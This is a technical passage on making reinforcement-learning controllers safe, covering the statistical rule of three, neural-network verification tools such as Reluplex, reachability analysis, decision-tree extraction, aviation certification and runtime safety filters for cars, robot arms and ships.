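A fair comparison with conventional controllers would be relatively easy to run. Engineers could take one robot, tune a learned controller and a conventional one until they performed equally well on average, and run the same adversarial search against both, with the same limits and computing budget. They would then compare the smallest disturbance that topples the robot under each controller, repair both controllers, and search again. For people, the nearest equivalent would be to have skilled operators steer the robot remotely over many sessions while the search disturbs it. The operators would learn as they went, so the test would have to report both their early and late results.

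It would also have to measure how often each controller fails in ordinary use. Suppose one robot falls once in 10,000 hours of normal work but an adversary can topple it with 5 newtons, while another falls once in 1,000 hours but withstands any force below 50 newtons. The first is the better choice for an empty warehouse, and the second may be better where somebody wants to knock it over. Traffic falls between these cases. Gleave and colleagues point out that even an ideal driver may be exploitable, since driving depends on cooperation, and a car can't avoid every driver who is determined to hit it. The relevant worst case for a car is therefore limited to what other road users might plausibly do, and somebody has to decide what that includes.

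## Proving a trained controller safe before it is used

Once engineers have decided which situations a controller must handle safely, they can test it in a sample of them or try to prove that it is safe in all of them. Testing works for a controller of any size. Proof can cover rare cases that testing would miss, but so far it has worked only for small networks over short periods.

### What a clean test record is worth

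Suppose a controller fails in a fraction $p$ of trials. The chance that it passes $n$ independent trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. That chance falls to 5% when $pn$ reaches about 3. After $n$ trials without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that

$$p < \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a controller that passes 300 trials without a failure probably fails less than 1% of the time, which is a weak guarantee for anything that runs all day.

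Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation for road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 3 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. If one fatal crash occurred, the limit would rise to about 4.7/$n$, and the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

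The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use and that the controller stays the same. Strictly, the count restarts at zero whenever the policy is retrained. Simulation lowers the cost of trials but still relies on the first assumption. At Apple's price of under $5 per million simulated kilometres, 275 million miles would cost about $2,200, but the resulting bound would apply to simulated traffic. No number of failure-free trials protects against an opponent who looks for failures, as KataGo's record showed.

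### Collision advice from 300 artificial neurons

The best-known proofs about a neural network controller concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes in the distance, direction and speed of a nearby aircraft and advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that its own aircraft is clear of conflict.

ACAS Xu's designers wrote down a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move, computed the best advice for each situation, and stored the results in a table, rather than training the system by trial and error. The table took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers used its entries as labels to train 45 small networks that reproduce it in under three megabytes. ACAS Xu is therefore a poor example of reinforcement learning, but it is still a good test of verification because a verifier needs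 only the finished network's weights.

Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that these tests could not rule out faults on untested inputs, and set out to prove properties for whole ranges of inputs.

Each of the 45 networks has 300 rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). Once the on–off pattern is fixed, the network reduces to a set of linear equations and inequalities, and the standard simplex algorithm can quickly determine whether any input produces a forbidden output. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{90}$, which is far too many to check one by one.

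Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, puts off most of those choices. It treats the input and output of each unit as two separate variables and lets their values be temporarily inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, as the simplex method repairs violated limits. Reluplex splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when a unit has needed five repairs. After it had split on about 10% of the units, the limits it had derived by then often settled the rest.

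To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If the search covers every case and finds none, the property holds.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
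| With an intruder close by on the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | not given |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | false | 11 hours |

The false property revealed that, for at least one input, the network's advice disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network.

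Another property was false because the people who wrote it had made a mistake. They had expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder was far away and slow, but it was in 35 networks. After reconsidering, they accepted this behaviour because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when that advice was to turn. A verifier can check only the properties people write down, and people can get these wrong, just as they can get rewards wrong.

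General-purpose solvers did badly on these networks. On eight simple warm-up questions, with a limit of four hours each, the best of five such solvers answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight in under two minutes each. But Reluplex calculated with rounded numbers, so a rounding error could in principle have made a proof invalid.

These tools have improved rapidly since then. ACAS Xu is still one of the problems in their annual competition, but by 2025 the organisers allowed no more than six hours for a complete set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A correct answer earns 10 points, but a wrong one loses 150 because a false proof is a serious failure.

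### Following the car and its controller together

Reluplex proved facts about single pieces of advice, but not that two aircraft following that advice would stay apart. That depends on how the aircraft move after each piece of advice and what the network advises next. Engineers call verifying the network alone an open-loop problem, and verifying it together with the machine it controls a closed-loop problem.

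The usual closed-loop method computes the reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in after a given time. If $R_k$ is the set after $k$ steps, then

$$R_{k+1} = \{\, f(s, \pi(s), w) : s \in R_k,\; w \in W \,\}$$

where $f$ is the model of how the machine moves, $\pi$ is the policy, and $W$ contains every disturbance the model allows, such as gusts of wind. If no $R_k$ contains a collision, the system is safe for as long as the calculation ran. Nobody can usually compute these sets exactly, so tools compute slightly larger ones. When a larger set avoids every collision, so does the true one. When it doesn't, the answer is "unknown", because the overlap may lie in the part that isn't really reachable.

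The extra size is the central difficulty, and a car approaching a stalled van is enough to show why. Suppose the car is between 10 and 12 metres away and moving at 4 to 5 metres per second. Its controller chooses a braking rate

$$b = \max(0,\; v - 0.2\,d)$$

and holds it for one second, where $v$ is the speed and $d$ the distance. This is a neural network with a single ReLU.

The simplest calculation treats each quantity as a separate interval. The term $0.2d$ lies between 2.0 and 2.4, so the braking lies between 4 − 2.4 = 1.6 and 5 − 2.0 = 3.0. Subtracting that from the speed gives a next speed between 4 − 3.0 = 1.0 and 5 − 1.6 = 3.4. This range is too wide because its lower end combines the slowest car with the hardest braking, and the controller brakes that hard only when the car is fast. Since braking is always positive here, the next speed is exactly $v - (v - 0.2d) = 0.2d$, which lies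 between 2.0 and 2.4, a range one-sixth as wide.

Errors of this kind compound, because each step starts from the range that the previous step widened. In the table below, the car moves each second at the average of its old and new speeds.

| Time | Speed, exact (m/s) | Speed, separate intervals (m/s) | Distance, exact (m) | Distance, separate intervals (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2.0 to 2.4 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 6.5 to 8.8 | 5.8 to 9.5 |
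| 2 s | 1.3 to 1.8 | −1.2 to 3.4 | 4.9 to 6.7 | 2.4 to 9.6 |
| 3 s | 1.0 to 1.3 | −4.2 to 3.4 | 3.7 to 5.2 | −1.0 to 12.3 |

After two seconds the interval calculation can't rule out that the car is reversing. After three it can't rule out that the car has hit the van, although the real car is at least 3.7 metres away. (Adding the fact that brakes never make a car reverse would remove the negative speeds but not the collision.)

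Better tools track the source of each uncertainty. They write the distance as $11 + e_1$ and the speed as $4.5 + 0.5e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ can each be anything from −1 to 1. The braking is then $2.3 - 0.2e_1 + 0.5e_2$. Subtracting it from the speed cancels $e_2$ and leaves $2.2 + 0.2e_1$, which ranges from exactly 2.0 to 2.4. Mathematicians call a set written this way a zonotope, and several leading tools use zonotopes or more flexible variants.

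The bounds become somewhat looser again whenever a ReLU might be either on or off. If its input $x$ could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, its output follows a bent line, which a zonotope can't represent. The tool therefore encloses the bend in a straight band, from $0.5x$ to $0.5x + 0.5$, and adds a new uncertainty for the band's width. For a network with 200 units, the tool may do this dozens of times per decision, and the machine's curved motion adds further approximations.

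The standard remedy is to cut the set of starting states into small pieces and follow each one separately, since fewer units are undecided in a small piece. This works well for systems with few variables, but with 12 variables, cutting each variable's range into ten gives a trillion pieces.

### One step that covers all the others

We can avoid the long chain of steps. Suppose the car's speed in metres per second is at most $d$, its distance from the van in metres. The controller makes the next speed at most $0.2d$, so the car's average speed over the second is at most $(d + 0.2d)/2 = 0.6d$. At least $0.4d$ metres remain, and the new speed is at most half of that, so the condition holds again after one second and, by the same reasoning, after every later second. The condition holds at the start because the car is moving at no more than 5 metres per second and is at least 10 metres away, so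 it never reaches the van.

Logicians call such a condition an inductive invariant. It reduces a question about unlimited time to one about a single step, which is much closer to the problems that Reluplex and its successors solve. But somebody has to find the condition, and one that is obvious for a car described by two variables may be very hard to guess for a drone.

Researchers increasingly train a second network to help prove that a controller is safe. This network often represents a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. If a verifier confirms those properties throughout a region, every run that starts within a suitable part of that region must settle at the goal. Kaulen and colleagues' competition includes two sets of problems of this type, with at most six inputs. One set concerns a drone moving in a vertical plane and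 uses a small trained network to model the drone's motion, so how well a proof applies to a real drone depends on how closely that network matches it.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

A separate yearly competition covers closed-loop problems. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe how four tools performed on 12 of these problems in July 2026. No controller had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, and no system had more than 12 state variables. All the controllers received exact state values rather than camera images.

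| Task | Hidden layers | State variables | Decisions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe gap to a braking car | 5 of 20 neurons | 6 | 50 in 5 s | all four tools proved it |
| Drone settles at a set height | 3 of 64 | 12 | 50 in 5 s | two tools proved it, one couldn't |
| Robot avoids an obstacle | 2 of 64 | 4 | 30 in 6 s | depended on how the controller was trained |
| Balance a pole on a cart | not stated | 4 | 500 in 10 s | one tool, for a smaller starting range |
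| Spacecraft approaches another | 2 of 256 | 4 | 40 in 40 s | no tool for the full starting range |

The cruise-control problem is a larger version of the car and the van. The lead car suddenly slows, and the car behind must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds' travel at its own speed. In signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time, this is

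$$\square_{[0,5]}\,\big(D_{\text{rel}} \ge 10 + 1.4\, v_{\text{ego}}\big)$$

where the square means "at every moment" and the subscript gives the five seconds in question. Every tool proved it in under four seconds. The result covers one manoeuvre by the lead car, from starting speeds known to within 0.2 metres per second.

Another problem tests the network together with the motion of the aircraft, which Reluplex did not do, for a related system that advises climbing or descending. One aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below it, and must stay more than 100 feet above or below the other for ten seconds. The tools proved this for a descent of 19.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. At 22.5 feet per second, the aircraft kept its separation if the pilot always chose the middle of the accelerations the advice permitted, but not if the pilot always chose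 the one that brought the aircraft closer together. A proof about the network alone could not have revealed that the result depended on the pilot.

The spacecraft controller is the most relevant failure here because its developers trained it with reinforcement learning. The spacecraft's speed limit drops as it gets closer to its target. Simulated runs look stable, but the reachable set computed by one tool, CORA, grew until it was useless. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the curved shape of the speed limit, the only one of its kind in the competition.

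The small gap between the craft's starting speed and the speed limit may also matter. In the worst corner of the starting range, the craft is moving at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so overestimating the speed by 2% is enough to make the proof fail. Another tool, JuliaReach, proved the property when the range of starting velocities was half as wide.

Training can also make a controller easier to verify. For the obstacle-avoidance problem, developers used reinforcement learning to train two controllers with the same design. They trained the first in the ordinary way. For the second, they replaced each exact state during training with a small set of possible states and adjusted the weights to suit the whole set. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second. The result is encouraging, but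 the report doesn't give the two controllers' rewards, so it is unclear whether the second performs worse.

These limits are changing slowly. The 2026 competition reused the 12 problems from 2025. JuliaReach became much faster on several of them, but the other three tools took about as long as before, and the list of solved problems hardly changed. In their survey of the field, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the growing complexity of learned robot policies, which has made them useful but also hard to analyse.

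### Could anyone verify MonoRace?

MonoRace, the drone that won in Abu Dhabi in 2025, is an interesting test case for verification because its policy is small. The policy has three layers of 64 neurons, the same as the verification competition's drone controller, which CORA verified in 33 seconds. Its 192 hidden units are fewer than the 300 in each ACAS Xu network.

Racing is a much harder problem than settling at a height, however. The competition's drone starts level, with no rotation, and makes ten decisions a second for five seconds. MonoRace makes 500 a second, or about 8,300 in a race of 16.56 seconds. Making decisions more often also adds difficulty, because each one introduces a little looseness. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this is why most tools failed on balancing a pole at 50 decisions a second.

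The drone model is also larger. Bahnam and colleagues describe the drone with 17 variables, including the speeds of its four motors, and about 30 physical parameters that they varied in training. A proof covering the same variation would have to treat each parameter as an additional unknown.

Proving a whole race safe is therefore out of reach for now, but engineers could try to do it gate by gate. The drone passes a gate roughly every 0.8 seconds, or 400 decisions. If an engineer could define a set of safe states in front of each gate, and prove that the drone always gets from one set to the next without touching anything, the 11 short proofs would together guarantee safety for any number of laps. This extends the invariant argument from a single condition to a circuit. It might work for the cautious M23 network, which Delft had trained to fly through much narrower gates than the real ones.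 It seems less likely to work for M16, which flew closer to the limit, leaving less room for loose estimates.

Even a complete proof would leave out the vision system, so it would have to assume, for example, that the drone's estimate of its position is never wrong by more than 20 centimetres. Bahnam and colleagues note that their policy assumes a perfect estimate, which is never available. In a simulation of the track with realistic delays, the typical error was about 10 centimetres. But M17 crashed when vibration overloaded the accelerometer and the estimate went badly wrong, so the proof's assumption would have failed on exactly the flights where the guarantee was needed.

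Verifying the vision network itself raises a different problem, because nobody has a formula for the set of all images that contain a gate. A drone team wants to know whether the network finds the gate in every such image. For image networks, tools typically check only whether small changes to a particular photograph, sometimes to a single pixel, can change the answer. The input size of 384 by 384 pixels doesn't by itself rule out verification, since the 2025 competition included an image classifier with about 150,000 inputs.

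One partial solution is to replace the camera with another network. In a problem from the 2025 competition, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. Its controller is joined to a network that generates pictures of the taxiway from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, few enough for existing tools to handle. The result holds for every picture the generator can produce, but not for a puddle or a low sun that it can't reproduce.

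### Turning the network into a decision tree

Another approach replaces the network with a decision tree that keeps the learned behaviour. The tree leads to an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the speed is above 4 and whether the distance is below 11. Each path through the tree covers a simple region of states, so a verifier has far fewer difficult cases to check.

Training a good decision tree directly by trial and error is difficult. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, instead trained a neural network with reinforcement learning and then trained a tree to copy it. Their method, VIPER, builds on DAgger, with the network as the expert. The tree therefore learns from labels, but the network supplies them.

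VIPER's improvement is to concentrate on the states where mistakes are expensive. It draws each state for training with a probability proportional to

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward the network expects to collect from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is what it would collect if it first took action $a$. The difference is what the worst possible action would cost. When a car is on an empty road, almost any action is fine and the difference is small. One length from the van it is enormous. The resulting trees were about a tenth of the size of those that plain DAgger produced, with fewer than 1,000 nodes.

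Bastani and colleagues tried this on three tasks and proved something different about each. In a simplified version of the video game Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent, they set out to prove that the tree never misses the ball. Their invariant was that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The verifier found a case near the edge of the screen where the tree missed, and the proof succeeded after they made the paddle slightly longer. For the full Atari game they had no equations of motion, so they could prove only that small changes to the input would not alter the tree's action. For balancing a pole on a cart, they used a polynomial approximation of the physics to prove that the pole returns to upright from a region around the goal.

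The trees matched the networks' performance on all three tasks, but each task has a maximum score and both kinds of policy reached it, so their scores could not show which was better. A race has no such maximum, and a tenth of a second matters. The trees also chose from a short list of actions, such as left, right or stay. A tree that had to set four motors smoothly from MonoRace's 24 inputs would need a separate leaf for every small change in the commands. It would probably be either very large, which would make it harder to verify, or coarse, which would make the drone slower. The three experiments can't show how severe that trade-off is.

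### What a proof assumes, and what regulators accept

These proofs, like those about the car and the van, hold only within a model's assumptions. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, regard a proof for one well-modelled environment as necessary but not sufficient, since real systems meet conditions that their designers did not anticipate. Engineers can widen the assumptions to cover an icy road, for instance, but this enlarges the reachable sets and often makes the car drive more slowly. They can also check during operation whether the model still fits.

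Aviation is a useful guide to what regulators will accept because it already demands strong evidence about software. Its existing standards, such as DO-178 for airborne software, suit programs that engineers write to meet a list of requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that these standards are insufficient for machine learning, where the behaviour comes from data.

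The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been filling the gap with a series of concept papers. Issue 02 offers guidance for Level 1 and Level 2 machine learning, EASA's terms for systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA (2026) announced that Proposed Issue 03 would extend the guidance to "additional AI techniques, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI". Issue 03 also adds Level 3, advanced automation, in which the human user may be elsewhere or not involved during the operation.

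European guidance on reinforcement learning is still a proposal. Comments closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA was still calling the document Proposed Issue 03 in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September. The formal rules are further behind. EASA's rule-making task builds on Issue 02, according to *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the agency document that sets out the task.

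Reinforcement learning will probably not fit well into a framework built around data. An assessor can check a set of labelled examples for errors and gaps before training begins. A policy trained by trial and error generates its own examples during training, so the assessor would have to examine the simulator, the reward and the starting situations instead.

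## Checking every action while the machine runs

A safety filter, also called a shield, is a separate program that checks each action the policy proposes against the machine's current situation, and blocks or replaces any action it can't show to be safe. With a filter, engineers don't need to prove the whole policy safe in advance.

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, where Krasowski wrote the dissertation on safe reinforcement learning, has built such filters for cars, robot arms and ships. Checking actions one at a time makes the problem much smaller, because a car's filter has to consider only the few vehicles around it at that moment, rather than all the traffic it could ever meet. The check also doesn't depend on the inner workings of the neural network, so a policy with ten million parameters is no harder to check than MonoRace's policy with ten thousand,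 and engineers can keep the same filter when they retrain a policy. But the filter has to finish checking each action before it is due, for as long as the machine runs.

### Soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods in this field by how strong an assurance they give.

A soft constraint penalises unsafe behaviour without ruling it out. GT Sophy's collision penalties were soft constraints. Other methods set a limit, such as an average of one collision per thousand runs, and search for the best policy within it. The policy usually gets safer as training goes on, but any single run can still end in a crash.

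A probabilistic guarantee limits how often the machine will break a rule. Krasowski describes one that needs no equations of motion. Engineers run the controller $K$ times from randomly drawn starting conditions, measure how close each run came to breaking the rule, and note the worst result. They can then be confident, to a degree of at least

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^K,$$

that a share $1-\varepsilon$ of further runs will turn out no worse. With 300 runs and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the confidence is 95%, which is the rule of three again. The further runs have to resemble the sampled ones, so the engineers must repeat the test after reinforcement learning has changed how the controller behaves.

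A hard guarantee means that the machine never breaks the rule as long as the model's assumptions hold. The model therefore needs firm limits, such as a maximum wind speed of 10 metres per second. If the model only gives a probability for each wind speed, with no maximum, a hard guarantee is generally impossible. The Munich group's filters mostly aim for hard guarantees, both during and after training.

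### One car, three filters

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stalled van 12 metres ahead. The car can brake at up to 5 m/s², and its controller chooses a new action every half second. Braking fully now would take 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres, so the car can stop with two metres to spare.

The policy proposes holding its speed. The filter calculates where the car would stop if it did this for half a second and then braked as hard as possible. For an acceleration $a$, which is negative when braking, the total distance is

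$$d(a) = 10 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}a \times 0.5^2 + \frac{(10 + 0.5a)^2}{2 \times 5}$$

| Action (m/s²) | Speed after half a second (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 11 | 17.4 | no |
| 0 | 10 | 15.0 | no |
| −2.5 | 8.75 | 12.3 | no |
| −5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | yes |

An action replacement filter swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that doesn't depend on the action the policy proposed. The replacement is often an emergency manoeuvre, here braking at 5 m/s², although some filters pick a safe action at random.

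Action projection instead finds the safe action closest to the proposed one. Setting $d(a) = 12$ gives a braking rate of about 2.85 m/s², the gentlest safe rate. This interferes less at first, but half a second later the car needs all of its remaining 7.36 metres to stop, so full braking is its only safe action. If it had braked fully from the start, it would have had 7.6 metres left and needed only 5.6 to stop, so it could have eased off to about 2.1 m/s².

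With action masking, the filter removes the unsafe options before the policy chooses. From a menu of +2, 0, −2.5 and −5, only −5 remains. When several options remain, the filter rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one:

$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \,\text{safe}} \pi(a' \mid s)}$$

If the van were half a metre further away, braking at 2.5 would also be safe. A policy that originally braked at 2.5 with probability 0.10 and at 5 with probability 0.05 would then choose them with probabilities 0.67 and 0.33.

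Replacement is the easiest to compute because it needs only one action known to be safe. Masking must check every available action. Projection must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and small rounding errors can make that problem unsolvable.

All three filters rely on the same argument by induction. Each filter accepts an action only if full braking would still work afterwards, so a safe action is always available at the next step. If the van might move, the filter replaces the van's position with the set of positions it could reach in the time the car needs to stop.

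### Comparing the filters

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three types on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and hovering a drone that moves in a vertical plane while random disturbances push it. They used five standard learning algorithms, counting PPO with continuous actions and PPO with a menu of actions separately. They trained each configuration ten times.

No filtered policy left the safe states during training or in the tests afterwards. The table gives average rewards for three of the algorithms on the drone task, where closer to zero is better. TD3 is a more stable successor to DDPG, the algorithm used in the robot-arm experiment.

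| Algorithm | No filter | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, menu of actions | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

The first two rows make the filters look better than they are, because the unfiltered policies there had evidently not learned to hover. Their violation rates were about 95% in the final tests. The last row is a fairer comparison, because its unfiltered policy learned the task and had no violations in the final tests. Replacement almost matched that policy, while projection and masking did worse.

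Replacement also performed best on average over all five algorithms, and it interfered less than projection. With soft actor-critic, for example, replacement changed 5% of the policy's actions, compared with 52% for projection. Krasowski and colleagues say that projection leaves the machine at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain. The car has the same problem after braking at 2.85.

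A filter also complicates learning. Suppose the policy's action is to hold speed, the filter brakes instead, and the run goes well. If the update credits holding speed, the policy isn't trained to avoid that bad action and continues to rely on the filter. If the update credits braking, it reinforces an action the policy didn't choose, which disrupts algorithms such as PPO that are designed to learn from the policy's own actions. When Krasowski and colleagues trained continuous PPO in this second way, with random replacement, the filter still had to correct 86% of the policy's actions after training.

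A small penalty each time the filter intervened worked best. For PPO choosing from a set list of actions, with an emergency controller supplying the replacement actions, the penalty reduced interventions from 41% of steps to 1% and improved the average reward from −0.34 to −0.19.

The pendulum has two state variables and the drone has six. Krasowski and colleagues think the results are likely to carry over to real machines, because engineers can often describe a complicated machine with a simple model plus a bounded error. They did not test this, and their way of describing the safe set requires too much computation for systems with many more variables.

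### A robot arm beside a person

Working near people is harder, because nobody has equations for what a person will do next. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) built a replacement filter for a simulated six-joint arm mounted on a workbench. The simulated person's movements came from a motion-capture recording of someone walking up to the bench and using a wrench.

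The policy chose a new target for the joints five times a second. The filter checked the resulting movement 250 times a second, and each check took about half a millisecond. It calculated the region the arm would pass through while stopping, and the region the person's body could reach by then. It assumed that no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second, a figure from a safety standard. If the two regions didn't overlap, the arm carried on for another four milliseconds. Otherwise the arm followed the stopping movement that the filter had approved one step earlier. With the limits used in the simulation, a joint at full speed takes about 0.2 seconds to stop, and in that time a hand could move 40 centimetres.

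This guarantees that the arm will be stationary before anyone touches it, but a person can still walk into it.

In the first experiment, the arm had to reach randomly chosen positions. Without the filter, it hit the person while moving in about 20% of runs, but it never did so with the filter. Both versions ended up reaching the goal in about 65% of runs, though the unfiltered arm learned slightly faster. Most of the filtered arm's failed runs timed out, usually because the person was blocking the way.

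In the second experiment, the direct route to the goal passed through the person, so the arm had to go round or wait. The unfiltered arm hit the person in nearly every run during the first half of training and in about a quarter of runs during the second half. The filtered arm learned to reach the goal, but the unfiltered arm never did. Thumm and Althoff attribute this to collisions ending the run, which meant the unfiltered arm rarely got far enough to discover a way round. The filtered arm stopped and could try something else.

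The reward may have contributed to this. The agent lost one point for each step that did not reach the goal, so crashing early could limit its total penalty. Similarly, Jurgenson and Tamar's arm could score better by hitting a box if its step penalty were too high. However, Thumm and Althoff also tried a large penalty for collisions, and it did not help.

### Ships that follow written rules

Stopping is often impractical at sea. When two powered ships are on crossing courses, the law also requires one to give way and the other to keep its course and speed, so that each crew knows what the other will do. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) built a filter that enforces the international collision rules.

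They first had to translate the rules from legal language into temporal logic, as with the safe gap in the cruise-control problem. In simplified form, the rule for two ships meeting head-on could be written as

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{head-on} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,t]}\;\text{turn to starboard}\big)$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some moment in the next $t$ seconds". As a check on an earlier version of the translation, Krasowski and Althoff applied it to about 500 recorded encounters between ships. Most of the ships complied, as one would expect if the formulas captured the rules correctly.

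The rules can conflict, so the filter ranks them. Holding course has the lowest priority, the duty to give way ranks above it, and an emergency rule ranks highest. If the other ship does not act as the rules require and a collision becomes likely, the emergency rule applies and an emergency controller takes over. At other times, a search finds the manoeuvres that comply with the rules, and masking restricts the policy to them.

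In tests on dangerous encounters, the filtered policy always followed the formalised rules, never collided and reached its goal at a high rate. Even after training, policies without the filter often broke the rules and collided, including one whose reward took the rules into account. The proof covers compliance with the rules but not the absence of collisions, which was only observed in tests. If the other ship behaves badly enough, the emergency controller can only reduce the risk of collision.

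A filter of this kind can make a policy more predictable as well as safer, because other crews know the rules it enforces. A filter that only prevented collisions would not make the policy more predictable. The self-play cars in the Tartu simulation avoided each other at give-way lines, but often went in the opposite order from the one human drivers expect.

Krasowski and Althoff considered only two ships at a time, because the rules can conflict when there are three. A ship might have to hold its course for one neighbour and turn away from another. No filter can guarantee compliance with conflicting rules, so regulators would have to resolve the conflicts first.

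### How much performance does safety cost?

Researchers have long assumed that safety limits performance. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, Singh, Barto and colleagues (1993) chose a robot's set of actions so that it could form few unacceptable policies while exploring. They accepted that the robot might then miss the best solution, and argued that this was a reasonable trade-off in many problems.

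Some loss of reward is unavoidable when a filter guarantees that the machine never crashes. Under the reward for the car and the van, a manoeuvre that saved one step but crashed once in a thousand runs came out about 0.008 ahead on average. The filter has to forbid that manoeuvre, so better design can't recover the 0.008.

A filter can also lower performance by forbidding safe actions. Krasowski reports that in simulated city driving, checks on lane changes and lane following raised the share of trips that reached their goal. Adding a check at junctions prevented the collisions that the lane checks had missed, but it cut that share substantially. The junction check did not include right-of-way rules, so the car waited until the junction was certain to be free. On motorways, a similar filter improved training, and the car reached its goal only slightly less often.

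Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a perfect filter eliminates this second loss. Such a filter intervenes only when an action could take the machine outside the largest set of states from which it can stay safe indefinitely, so a policy can carry out every safe action and no unsafe one. The best policy trained with the filter therefore gets as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the rule. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type will also converge with the filter in place.

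The theorem compares the filtered policy with the best safe policy, so the 0.008 is still lost. It also concerns long-run performance and doesn't predict how fast a policy will learn. Its most demanding condition is a perfect filter, and the standard exact method for computing one works only for systems with up to about six continuous state variables.

In their experiments, Oh and colleagues therefore used approximate filters, built around a neural network trained to steer a small simulated vehicle out of danger. In one task the vehicle had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to drive quickly round a circle inside a square of walls. The first filter relied on a learned estimate of which states were safe, and it reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The second simulated each proposed action followed by the escape manoeuvre, and accepted the action only if the vehicle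 would come to a safe stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each task.

In the goal task, the filtered policies did about as well as the unfiltered one. In the circle task, the policy trained with the simulating filter learned much faster and finished with a higher score. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is because the circle task rewards driving fast near the walls, which leads an unfiltered policy into many crashes, each of which ends the run. In the goal task, the way past the pillars is often clear, so a filter prevents less wasted practice.

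The robot arm showed the same pattern. Filters seem to speed up learning when the reward draws the policy towards danger and a crash ends the run early. They make little difference, or slow learning slightly, when most routes are safe. The effect on final performance depends mainly on how many safe actions the filter blocks by mistake.

None of these experiments involved a controller as fast as GT Sophy or Swift, and a filter would probably reduce performance more in racing. For example, if the road might be wet, the filter might have to assume that the brakes can manage only 4 m/s² instead of 5. At 10 metres per second, the stopping distance then rises from 10 metres to 12.5. If that assumption were fixed, the car would have to brake 2.5 metres earlier even on dry days and would lose time at every corner.

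### What the guarantee depends on

A filter whose model allows for too little variation in the machine's behaviour, on the other hand, gives a false guarantee. If the filter assumes braking of 5 m/s² and the real brakes manage only 4, the car that was 12 metres from the van hits it at 2 metres per second even if it brakes fully at once. Engineers can widen the model's limits until they cover all the behaviour recorded from the real machine. They can also give the filter several models. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Fulton and Platzer's method remains safe as long as at least one of its models is correct at all times.

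The filter also needs an estimate of the machine's state, with known limits on the error. Vibration threw off MonoRace's position estimate, and a filter using that estimate would have checked actions against the wrong position. The assumption about the person beside the robot arm can also fail, because a hand can move faster than 2 metres per second.

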